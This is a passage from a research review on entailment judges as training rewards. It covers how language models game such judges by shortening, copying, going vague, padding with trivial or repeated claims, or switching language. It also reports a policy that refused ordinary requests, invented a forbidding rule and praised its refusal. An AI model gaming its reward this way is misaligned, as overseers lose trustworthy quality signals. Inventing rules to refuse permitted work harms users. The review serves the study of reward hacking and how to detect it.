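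Random noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero, an answer with proxy score s has an expected true reward of

s × Var(X) ÷ (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, only half of every gain in the proxy is real, but the true reward still keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes answers outside the range where the proxy was reliable. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

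Training against current language-model judges produces the same rise and fall. When Liu and colleagues used judges that gave a score without reasoning first, every policy ended in severe reward hacking, whether the judge had 1.7 or 14 billion parameters. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the decline.

### Predictions for entailment rewards

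The record of entailment judges as metrics suggests six changes to look for when a policy trains against one:

| Prediction | Flaw behind it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | The score ignores omissions, so deleting a doubtful sentence pays | Length, and how much of a reference answer the text covers |
| Fewer details | The judge wrongly rejects some supported claims, so each extra detail is a risk | Names, dates and numbers per sentence |
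| More copying | The judge accepts near-copies more readily than accurate paraphrases | Share of words in long verbatim matches with the source |
| Vaguer wording | A weak claim needs less support than a precise one but earns as much | Share of sentences that the question alone already supports |
| Irrelevant true statements | The judge ignores relevance, and averaging dilutes an unsupported claim | Share of supported claims that help to answer the question |
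| Persistent errors | The judge gives the faulty and the correct version the same score | Human-labelled errors of each type, before and after training |

Predicting both shorter answers and added filler could seem to fit any outcome, so each prediction needs to be tied to a particular reward formula. If the reward is an average over sentences, as in *SUMMAC*, training should shorten answers first, because deleting an unsupported sentence raises the average more than adding filler around it. Training should lengthen answers if the reward counts supported claims without dividing by the total number of claims.

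Training against an entailment judge should make a model's claims less specific, because a vaguer claim is less likely to be marked unsupported. For example, a source that gives the exact time of a morning earthquake also supports the claim that it happened in the morning. Training should not be expected to make the model hedge more, because judges often overlook a missing hedge.

A more accurate judge wouldn't prevent all of this. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, compared copied sentences with self-written ones in answers from models that had not yet trained on the reward. On average, the reward's judge found the self-written sentences unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often, depending on the dataset. Human labels on another set of answers showed the same gap, 12.2% against 1.9%. If ρ is the share of copied sentences and the two support rates stay fixed, the average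 reward is

R = 0.878 + 0.103ρ

An answer with no copying gets 0.878 on average, and a fully copied one gets 0.981. The human labels show that copied sentences are better supported, so even a perfect judge would reward copying. It would also reward leaving out details that the policy often gets wrong. Of the six predictions, only the one that unseen errors persist depends entirely on the judge's mistakes.

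GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it does little to separate good sentences from empty ones. Pham and colleagues calculated which sentences in the untrained models' answers an update would reinforce. Among the sentences it would affect, the update would reinforce 75.5% of the supported, self-written ones, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

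Some of these changes should appear sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased an otherwise ordinary judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 for certain words, a fixed format, blessings or self-praise, and tested each bias on two datasets. The policy exploited six of the eight combinations, starting anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It tended to find a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers. On one dataset, hacking began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, but only at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful ones.

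Supported text already tends to contain copying, so more copying should be among the first changes training produces. Stock phrases such as "the document discusses" also fool several judges, but a policy that seldom writes them may take much longer to learn to exploit them. The evidence on timing comes from one small model and six successful hacks, so it supports at most a rough order in which hacks appear.

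### Checking a judge before and during training

Before training, developers should measure the judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers, with separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections. Ordinary samples from the initial policy may not be enough, because Wen and colleagues found that they didn't consistently improve predictions of training results. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most informative when the better answer in each pair ranked near the top.

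One way to reach that range is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing many answers to each prompt and keeping the one the judge scores highest. People then label the answers that were kept. Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold scores were related in similar ways under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so this is a reasonable test to run before training. Labelling is the main expense. Estimating a false-acceptance rate of about 25% to within five points takes roughly 290 unsupported claims. If one claim in ten is unsupported, people have to label about 2,900 claims to find that many.

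Paired corrections, as in Ramprasad and Wallace's test, show whether fixing a known error raises the score more than paraphrasing or adding an unrelated source sentence does. If it doesn't, the policy can earn as much or more reward from those edits as from correcting the error.

The test should also include empty answers, stock phrases, unsupported claims in the source's own words, supported claims in different words, and claims whose evidence lies in separate passages. A judge that handles every known trick may still fail on new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained judges on phrases that had fooled them. This prevented every collapse the researchers had seen before, but another search found new phrases that the retrained judges accepted in 9% to 31% of cases.

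During training, a held-out judge can show when the reward stops reflecting the quality of the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. It also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. A growing gap between the judges is a warning sign, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient.

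Two judges' curves that rise together are weaker evidence, because judges tend to make the same errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading judges shared so many errors that their votes were worth only about two independent votes. If both judges overlook a missing condition, neither curve will show the problem.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows why people also need to read the answers. Their most successful policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them and praise its own refusal. The gold judge scored these answers highly, and adding warnings to its instructions did not prevent this. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose the policy's answers over those of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. The researchers discovered the trick by reading the answers, and found it consistently in the 100 examples they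 inspected.

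## Entailment probability as the reward

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used a small NLI classifier as one of several rewards for a neural news summarizer. The classifier never saw the article. Its premise was the human-written reference summary, and its hypothesis was one sentence of the generated summary at a time. The reward was

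average entailment probability × (tokens in the generated summary ÷ tokens in the reference summary)

Pasunuru and Bansal added the second factor, the length ratio, because very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores, so they knew from the start that entailment alone encouraged a model to write less. But the ratio has no upper limit, so a model could raise its reward by padding. A summary with an average probability of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.2 at half the length of the reference and 0.6 at one and a half times its length.

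They used the reference as the premise for two reasons. First, if the article entails the reference, it also entails whatever the reference entails. Second, when they tried the full article as the premise, it worked less well, most likely because the classifier was trained on short premises.

Training with the entailment reward raised the average entailment score from 27.2% to 29.0%, but a reward based on ROUGE alone raised it to 28.2%, so the entailment reward added only 0.8 points. The summaries didn't copy more from the articles, since the share of four-word sequences that don't occur in the article rose from 8.8% to 10.3%. The experiment reveals little about reward hacking, because it used only 5,000 training articles and barely changed the score.

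Later work scores the summary against the source, mainly because references are often unreliable. Most of the journalists' sentences that Maynez and colleagues checked contained unsupported words, and a judge that compares a summary with such a sentence rewards the same unsupported details. A reference also leaves out most of the article, so a correct detail missing from the reference counts as neutral and gets little reward. A source-based reward also works on articles that nobody has summarized.

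### Paying for the log-probability of entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) reported the founding experiment for source-based rewards in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They first fine-tuned Google's language model T5 on XSum, the dataset of about 200,000 BBC articles from which Maynez and colleagues had taken their sample. The fine-tuned model was both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference model for the KL penalty.

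The judge is another T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the NLI dataset ANLI. It takes the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, then outputs "1" for entailed or "0" for not entailed. The reward is the log-probability of "1". The policy receives it only at the final token, because an NLI model can't sensibly judge half a sentence. XSum summaries are single sentences, which avoids some of the problems that longer summaries cause.

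The total reward for a summary is

r = (1 − α) · log P(entailment) + α · log(anchor probability ÷ policy probability)

The second term is negative when the policy gives a summary a higher probability than the anchor does. Its average over samples is the KL penalty.

Taking the logarithm concentrates the reward on summaries that the judge firmly rejects. Raising the entailment probability from 0.01 to 0.10 earns 2.3, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 earns only 0.1. The constant α decides how far the policy may move to collect these gains. Here are two possible summaries of one article, with invented probabilities:

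| Entailment probability | Policy probability ÷ anchor probability | Reward with α = 0.1 | Reward with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.62 | −0.55 |
| 0.95 | 100 | −0.51 | −0.96 |

The better-supported summary is a hundred times as likely under the policy as under the anchor. It still gets a higher reward than the other summary when α is 0.1, but a lower one when α is 0.2.

Roit and colleagues trained policies at both settings. The lightly regularized policy (α = 0.1) also sampled its training summaries at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied, so the two policies differ in more than the penalty. For comparison, they trained a supervised model on only the 60% of training pairs that the judge passed.

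### Real gains and missed errors

Three raters read each summary of 100 test articles and answered yes or no to several questions. They had to answer no to the question about support if anything in the summary deviated even slightly from the article. The results for the 11-billion-parameter models were:

| | Supervised | Supervised, filtered data | Policy, α = 0.2 | Policy, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
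| Passed by the training judge (%) | 63.9 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Fully supported, according to raters (%) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Captures the main idea, according to raters (%) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Concise, according to raters (%) | 35.0 | 34.3 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| Question-based consistency score (Q²) | 41.1 | 43.0 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

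The lightly regularized policy gained 30.7 points with the judge and 29.3 points with the human raters. Because the human raters also saw a large gain, most of the improvement was real and not a result of fooling the judge. Reinforcement learning with the judge also raised the human score far more than using the judge to filter the training data, which added only four points, within the margin of error of about five.

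But the judge passed 94.7% of the policy's summaries, while the raters accepted only 56.6%. If both percentages describe the same summaries, then in every 100, the judge passed at least 38 that the raters rejected. The raters rejected about 43 of every 100, so the judge missed at least 88% of the faulty summaries. The same calculation for the supervised model gives a miss rate between 50% and 88%. Training had removed many of the errors the judge could detect, and most of those left were ones it couldn't. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't improve on errors "undetectable by the NLI reward".

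Some of the gap comes from the strict instructions, and all three raters agreed about support on only 60% of the examples. But a developer who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The size of the gain in human ratings also depends partly on the dataset. The raters found only 23.6% of the journalists' sentences fully supported, so the supervised model had learned to add unsupported details, and the reward partly reversed this. The supervised model's summaries of Reddit posts already passed the judge 94.1% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 99.4%. The question-based score rose from 74.3 to 77.6. Humans did not rate whether these summaries were supported, but there was evidently much less room for improvement.

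### Omissions and added details

The policy's summaries became about 18% shorter, and the share of their words that also appear in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%. Long copied passages remained rare, with a measure similar to the average length of copied stretches rising only from 0.79 to 0.98 words.

To see how training had changed individual summaries, Roit and colleagues then examined 60 articles for which the judge's verdict had flipped between two checkpoints of the strongly regularized policy, in most cases from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy left out a detail, such as a place, a time or a reason. In 13, it replaced a specific detail with a broader one, for example by saying that two astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In 16, it changed the main claim, and in eight, it swapped one detail for another. Some summaries changed in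 more than one way.

One early summary reported that two people "have been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" after a three-year-old boy died at a water park. The later version left out the suspected crime and gave the boy's age as four, and the judge accepted it.

The study didn't count how many of the 27 omissions removed supported rather than unsupported details. Raters found the main idea more often in the policy's shorter summaries, which suggests that the policy mostly dropped minor or unsupported material.

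The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did much worse. With the strongly regularized policy's settings, it learned to write summaries about half as long as the references, while the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed their summary length only slightly. Roit and colleagues offer two explanations. A larger policy may be better at satisfying both the judge and the KL penalty. The anchor also grows with the policy, and a larger anchor may give lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, which would raise the penalty for writing them. If the second explanation is right, the KL penalty's effectiveness depends on the quality of the anchor model.

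The errors that remained after training were mostly small additions. By majority vote, the raters found 39 of the lightly regularized policy's 100 summaries unsupported. In 28 of these, the policy had added a name, number, place or role that the article didn't mention. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. Five other summaries contradicted the article, and another five contained major inventions.

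The judge had accepted most of the 28. Roit and colleagues say the detail about O'Malley was true and suspect that the judge was relying on its own knowledge instead of the article, as GPT-4o-mini sometimes did with altered Wikipedia articles. If so, the reward teaches a policy to leave out additions that conflict with the judge's knowledge and lets it keep those that agree with it. The article doesn't support any of the additions it keeps, though many of them will be true.

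### EvidenceRL: grounding a diagnosis in a patient's record

In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied an entailment reward to a harder kind of text, the reasoning behind a medical diagnosis or a legal answer. In the medical task, a model reads the record of a heart patient in intensive care and returns five ranked diagnoses, each with a paragraph of reasoning. They used 3,700 patients' records for training and 1,000 for testing. In the legal task, the model answers multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam and explains its choice.

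The training method is GRPO with eight answers per prompt, and the reward has three parts:

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The format part checks that the answer has the required structure. In the medical task, the correctness part is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely resemble one in the patient's file, as measured by embeddings.

The grounding part uses a frozen NLI model trained on general and clinical sentence pairs. To avoid diluting the evidence in a long premise, EvidenceRL builds a separate premise for each section of the record. Every premise contains the patient's main complaint and recent history, followed by one section, such as the physical examination or the imaging report. The score for each premise is

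Δ = P(entailment) − P(contradiction)

EvidenceRL then keeps the score with the largest absolute value, rescales it as (Δ + 1) ÷ 2, and averages the results for the top three diagnoses. Unlike an entailment probability alone, Δ distinguishes contradicted claims from unmentioned ones.

Keeping only the largest magnitude makes the reward unstable when sections disagree. Here is one diagnosis scored in two slightly different versions, with invented numbers:

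| Section added to the history | Δ, first version | Δ, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Imaging | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| Catheterization | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECG | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Score kept | 0.80 | −0.85 |
| Rescaled | 0.90 | 0.075 |

The first version gets nearly the full reward even though the imaging report appears to contradict it. In the second, a change of 0.10 in one section's score removes almost all of the reward.

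Tamo and colleagues' reward scores individual sentences only in the legal task, although they describe it as "sentence-level". In that task, the judge splits the reasoning into sentences, compares each with an authoritative legal passage and averages the scores. In the medical task, the hypothesis is the whole paragraph of reasoning for a diagnosis. The prompt specifies paragraphs that combine exact values from the physical examination and the imaging report, so no single premise can entail such a paragraph unless the history repeats those values. The reward narrows the premise but keeps a long hypothesis, which is half of the mismatch that caused problems for the early summary judges.

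### Results in medicine and law

The main measure counts a prediction as evidence-based if it is correct and its grounding score exceeds 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prediction counts as a hallucination only if it is incorrect and scores below −0.5, a narrower definition than usual. These are the results for the medical task, before and after training:

| Model | Diagnostic accuracy (F1) | Average grounding × 100 | Evidence-based (%) | Hallucinations (%) |
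|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.0 → 54.5 | 47.6 → 78.7 | 31.8 → 61.6 | 11.6 → 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 → 53.9 | 21.3 → 61.1 | 27.4 → 55.3 | 17.7 → 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 → 46.8 | 36.3 → 56.0 | 35.1 → 42.4 | 13.4 → 7.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.5 → 49.3 | 23.5 → 40.5 | 31.0 → 38.0 | 14.4 → 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 52.2 → 54.9 | 39.0 → 48.4 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 8.5 → 7.0 |

The two Llama models improved far more than the Gemma models, and much of their gain came from better diagnoses. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of correct predictions rose from about 44% to 70%. If the proportion of correct predictions that were well grounded had stayed at 72.5%, the evidence-based share would still have risen to about 51%. Better grounding of correct predictions accounts for the remaining 10.6 points of the 29.8-point rise in the evidence-based share.

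An experiment that added parts of the reward in stages supports the same conclusion. Training Llama-3.2-3B for format and correctness alone raised its grounding, averaged over all sections, from 45.3 to 56.4, and adding the grounding reward raised it to 77.0, but that addition also lowered diagnostic accuracy from 57.5 to 54.5. In the two smaller Gemma models, the grounding reward erased more than half of the accuracy gained from the correctness reward. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy rose from 46.5 to 54.2 with the correctness reward, but only to 49.3 with both rewards.

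It is less certain what the medical grounding score measures. For the trained Llama-3.2-3B, the score averaged 78.7 when EvidenceRL kept the strongest section and 77.0 when it averaged over all sections. An ECG and a physical examination shouldn't support the same paragraph almost equally well. Perhaps the history, which every premise includes, contained most of the evidence, or perhaps the judge's scores depended mainly on how the paragraph was written. In one case that Tamo and colleagues excerpt, the trained model's reasoning cites a troponin level of 4.67 and an abnormal stress test, and scores +0.93. A supervised model's reasoning cites the same two findings and scores −0.35, though it names a different diagnosis. Scoring each paragraph against another patient's record would show how much the record affects the score, but the study doesn't do this.

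The legal results show the change in grounding more clearly, because accuracy hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B answered 57.3% of the questions correctly before training and 60.7% after. The test set reportedly has 173 questions, but the percentages and their margins of error fit 117, which would make this a gain of four questions. The evidence-based share rose from 18.8% to 41.0%, while correct answers with reasoning that contradicted the legal passage fell from 12.8% to 4.3% of all answers. Among correct answers, the proportion with well-grounded reasoning doubled, from 32.8% to 67.6%.

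The model therefore gave much the same answers, but its explanations matched the passage better. Tamo and colleagues conclude that the training changed how the model reasons. But the judge sees only the written explanation, so a model could also raise its score by choosing an answer some other way and then restating the passage. Tamo and colleagues do not report how much the explanations copied from the passage or how long they were, which might have helped distinguish these two possibilities.

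### Learning from pairs instead

Tamo and colleagues also used the grounding judge without reinforcement learning. Eight models wrote diagnoses for each training patient, and the judge scored them all. The researchers paired the best- and worst-grounded responses for each patient if the gap between their scores was large enough, regardless of whether the diagnoses were correct. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without sampling new answers, to teach each model to prefer the better-grounded response.

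| Model | Grounding, pairs | Grounding, GRPO | Evidence-based, pairs (%) | Evidence-based, GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.6 | 78.7 | 37.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 61.1 | 39.5 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.8 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.9 | 40.5 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 44.4 |

GRPO clearly did better than training on the pairs for the Llama models, the ones the paper discusses. On Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, training on the pairs produced better grounding and more evidence-based predictions, with almost the same diagnostic accuracy. The comparison is confounded because only GRPO had a reward for correct diagnoses, while the pairs let weaker models imitate stronger ones. Still, it shows that sampling and scoring new answers throughout training isn't always the better way to use an entailment judge.

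### A second judge

All of these medical grounding scores come from the NLI model that supplied the reward. To check for overfitting, Tamo and colleagues scored the same five models with a general-purpose NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-large, that had played no part in the medical training. The changes, in percentage points, ranged as follows across the models:

| Measure | Training judge | Held-out judge |
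|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based predictions | +5.3 to +29.8 | +1.0 to +16.0 |
| Hallucinations | −1.5 to −13.4 | −0.3 to −1.8 |
| Well-grounded share of correct predictions | +5.9 to +19.5 | +1.0 to +15.5 |

Every change was in the same direction under the held-out judge as under the training judge, but smaller. Evidence-based predictions rose by 29.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B under the training judge, but by at most 16.0 for any model under the held-out judge. The gap is proportionally largest for hallucinations, which fell by up to 13.4 points under the training judge and by at most 1.8 under the held-out judge.

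Tamo and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa gives smaller changes because it had no biomedical pretraining. A judge that handles clinical language poorly would give more uncertain scores, so fewer predictions would cross the thresholds of 0.5 and −0.5. Another possible explanation is that the policies partly overfitted to the training judge by learning phrasing that it happens to score highly. Both explanations predict smaller changes with DeBERTa, and both may be true.

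In the summarization experiment, the question-based score rose by only 13.8 points while the human score rose by 29.3. A second automatic measure can therefore understate a real gain, so the smaller numbers do not prove overfitting. However, a rise in evidence-based predictions is only weak evidence of better grounding, because correct diagnoses became more common and that alone would have raised the number. The rise in the well-grounded share of correct predictions is better evidence, but for at least one model it was only one point. Labels from clinicians could show whether grounding improved, but the study has none for grounding.

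Even this check goes further than some other work. *RSAT* (2026), a method that trains small language models to answer questions about tables, uses the same DeBERTa model for both the reward and the main measure of faithfulness. *RSAT* names this "train-eval circularity" as a limitation and calls for human evaluation of 50 to 100 examples.

### Changing the judge

*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four entailment judges as rewards for a model that searches medical literature and answers patients' questions. Each judge labelled the claims in an answer. Entailed claims received positive credit, neutral claims received none, and contradicted claims received a penalty. This credit scaled a separate reward for matching a reference answer.

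One judge, a medical language model that chose labels by their log-probability, classified more than 97% of claims as neutral. Nearly every answer therefore got the same reward, so the policy could learn almost nothing from it. This happened partly because the system had cut the evidence down to one or two sentences. Allowing more text raised the share of entailed claims from 0% to 35.7%. The same language model had reached 81.2% accuracy on NLI examples in earlier work, so high accuracy on such examples didn't guarantee a useful reward.

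GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, accepted claims too readily, and its prompt discouraged neutral verdicts. The policy cut its average answer from 394 characters to 130, since an answer with fewer claims is less likely to be contradicted. A penalty for very short answers brought the average back to 216 characters, but then the policy stopped searching in 98% of cases. Ji and colleagues added a bonus for searching. Later the policy began to answer in Chinese, which the judge's English prompt couldn't handle well, until they instructed it to answer in English.

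A fine-tuned PubMedBERT classifier, similar to the medical judge in EvidenceRL, led to none of these failures. Ji and colleagues' results hardly support their conclusion that a moderate signal trains better answers than a strong one. Similarity to physicians' answers was 0.600 with the classifier, 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.599 with the judge that called nearly everything neutral. Each result comes from a single training run, so these differences could be noise, and the classifier may have avoided harm without improving the answers.

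Copying stayed rare in the BBC summaries, but it became the main shortcut when Pham and colleagues trained models to write longer answers from retrieved passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. Plain GRPO raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of supported sentences from 87.1% to 98.9%, but it also raised the proportion of copied words from 38.8% to 72.8%. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected short answers it contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Adding a KL penalty kept copying near its starting level, but answers still became shorter and less informative, and refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%.

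The models' starting points probably explain much of the contrast. A model trained on one-sentence BBC summaries seldom copies long passages, so there was little copying for the reward to reinforce. Qwen3.5-9B already copied more than a third of its words before training.

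## The share of supported claims as the reward

Pham and colleagues could check each answer against passages in the prompt, but most factual questions come without a source. When a user asks for a biography, the judge has to find the evidence first, and a long answer can contain dozens of claims that each need different evidence. The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
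2. A search engine or a Wikipedia index returns passages for each claim.
3. An entailment judge decides whether those passages support the claim.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into a score, usually factual precision, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

### Three versions of the pipeline

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version in *FActScore* and tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single label per sentence would often have hidden the mix. If a biography makes 30 claims and Wikipedia supports 20, its FActScore is 66.7%. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusing to answer doesn't lower it. Leaving facts out doesn't lower it either. Min and colleagues therefore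 recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

Freelancers first checked the claims by hand, at about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5%. To save money, Min and colleagues then had one language model extract the claims and another judge each claim using retrieved passages. They report an error rate below 2%, but this figure compares average scores, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Labelling every claim at random gives a score of 50%, an error of only 8.3 points for ChatGPT. A reward depends on differences between individual answers, where errors are less likely to cancel out.

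SAFE, which Wei and colleagues released in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could score answers on more subjects. It also rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, and drops those it considers irrelevant. Its other change was to add a measure of recall. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer should contain, so SAFE sets a target of K supported claims:

recall = min(supported claims ÷ K, 1)

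The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in SAFE's original tests, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed the first step, the extraction of claims. FActScore and SAFE try to turn everything in an answer into claims, including "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one statement about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state that a reliable source could confirm, and it reads the surrounding sentences to resolve pronouns. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its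 main measure of factuality.

VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results don't settle it, and this happens often. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, fewer than 3% contradicted, and the other 42% inconclusive. In a separate sample, VeriScore marked as unsupported GPT-4o's claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues searched extensively and found nothing for or against it. Claims about causes and significance are especially hard to confirm. Search results may show that Chuck Norris won a karate championship and was considered one of the best martial artists in the world, but not that the win "solidified" his reputation.

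The number of unsupported claims also depends on which sources the judge searches. *FactAlign* (2024) used a cheaper version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia. Its counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the original's, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82. Training on such a score would reward a policy for choosing facts that are easy to look up over others it can state just as reliably.

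### Trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect FActScore by stating ten times that he is human. To see how far this goes, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on two kinds of bad biography. One kind was full of trivial claims, and the other repeated the easiest facts in different words. They also built a filter that removes such claims before the judge sees them. These were the scores, in per cent:

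| Metric | Ordinary biographies | Trivial claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| FActScore with the filter | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| SAFE | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| SAFE with the filter | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 |

Even GPT-2, a much weaker model, reached a FActScore of 82.2% by writing trivial claims. Padding could also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues falsified about half the correct claims in ordinary biographies, then added trivial or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals.

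The filter uses entailment in a different way, to compare claims with one another. Suppose a biography states that Michael Collins was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. A claim extractor may turn this into four claims, the last of which is that he was a pilot. The first claim entails the other three, so the filter keeps only one of the four. To choose, it gives each claim a weight of

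−log P(claim | a trivial statement about the subject)

where the trivial statement might be "Michael Collins is a person". If the probability that a person is a pilot were 0.05, that claim would weigh 3.0. If the probability of the full claim were 0.0001, it would weigh 9.2, and the filter would keep it. (Both probabilities are invented.) The filter can also lower the scores of normal answers. On medical questions, it reduced the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%.

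Jiang and colleagues taught the models these tricks from examples. Their experiment shows that the metrics can be gamed, but not that a policy would discover the same tricks through reinforcement learning.

### Learning from ranked answers

The first models trained on these scores did not obviously game them. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people, scored them with FActScore and formed every possible pair. They then used DPO to teach a model to prefer the higher-scoring biography in each pair. They did the same with answers to medical questions. The average number of claims per answer changed as follows for Llama-2-7B, compared with ordinary supervised training:

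| | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | 70% → 90% |
| Medical answers | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 64% → 78% |

A model that only wrote less would have lost correct claims too. Tian and colleagues also paid people to check answers from an older model, Llama-1-7B, against Wikipedia. In these checks, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% on biographies, about the same gain as FActScore measured. On medical answers it rose 18 points, from 66% to 84%, while FActScore measured a gain of 27. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but the answers became plainer, and some biographies no longer presented events in chronological order.

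*FLAME* (2024) built its biography pairs in the same way, comparing all 45 pairs among ten samples and discarding ties. Both studies ranked answers generated before this training began. That may explain why Tian and colleagues saw so little gaming, since a model can't easily learn a trick that none of the ranked answers uses.

### Scoring new answers during training

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) used the share of supported claims as a reward for newly sampled answers, partly because early reasoning models made more factual errors than similar models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% factual precision on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

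VeriScore was at first too slow to use as a reward, taking about two minutes to check one answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and judging in parallel, though extracting and judging the claims took 32 high-end GPUs. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that included reasoning before the response, choosing the most accurate of ten samples for each of about 3,000 questions. They then trained it with GRPO on 4,000 more questions.

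If F is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·[preferred to the reference answer]

The first term is factual precision, slightly reduced by the extra 1 in the denominator. The second term rewards detail, with each further supported claim adding less than the one before. The bracket in the third term equals 1 if the untrained base model judges the answer better than one it wrote itself, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

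Consider a short answer with 9 of 10 claims supported and a long one with 40 of 50 supported. Without the preference term, their rewards are:

| λ | 9 of 10 supported | 40 of 50 supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

The short answer scores higher until λ reaches about 0.024. The long answer contains 31 more supported claims but also nine more unsupported ones, so λ in effect sets how many errors a developer will accept in exchange for more information. VeriScore's own formula gives the short answer 0.43 and the long one 0.89 when K is 32, the value used for one of VeriScore's test sets. Chen and colleagues did not use K because they considered it too arbitrary.

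When μ is 0.1, the reward for being preferred to the reference answer is about three times the gap between the two answers at λ = 0. This ratio matters because Chen and colleagues use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small.

### What each term did

Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of terms. The results below are averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o comparing each model's answers with the base model's:

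| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Comparisons won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
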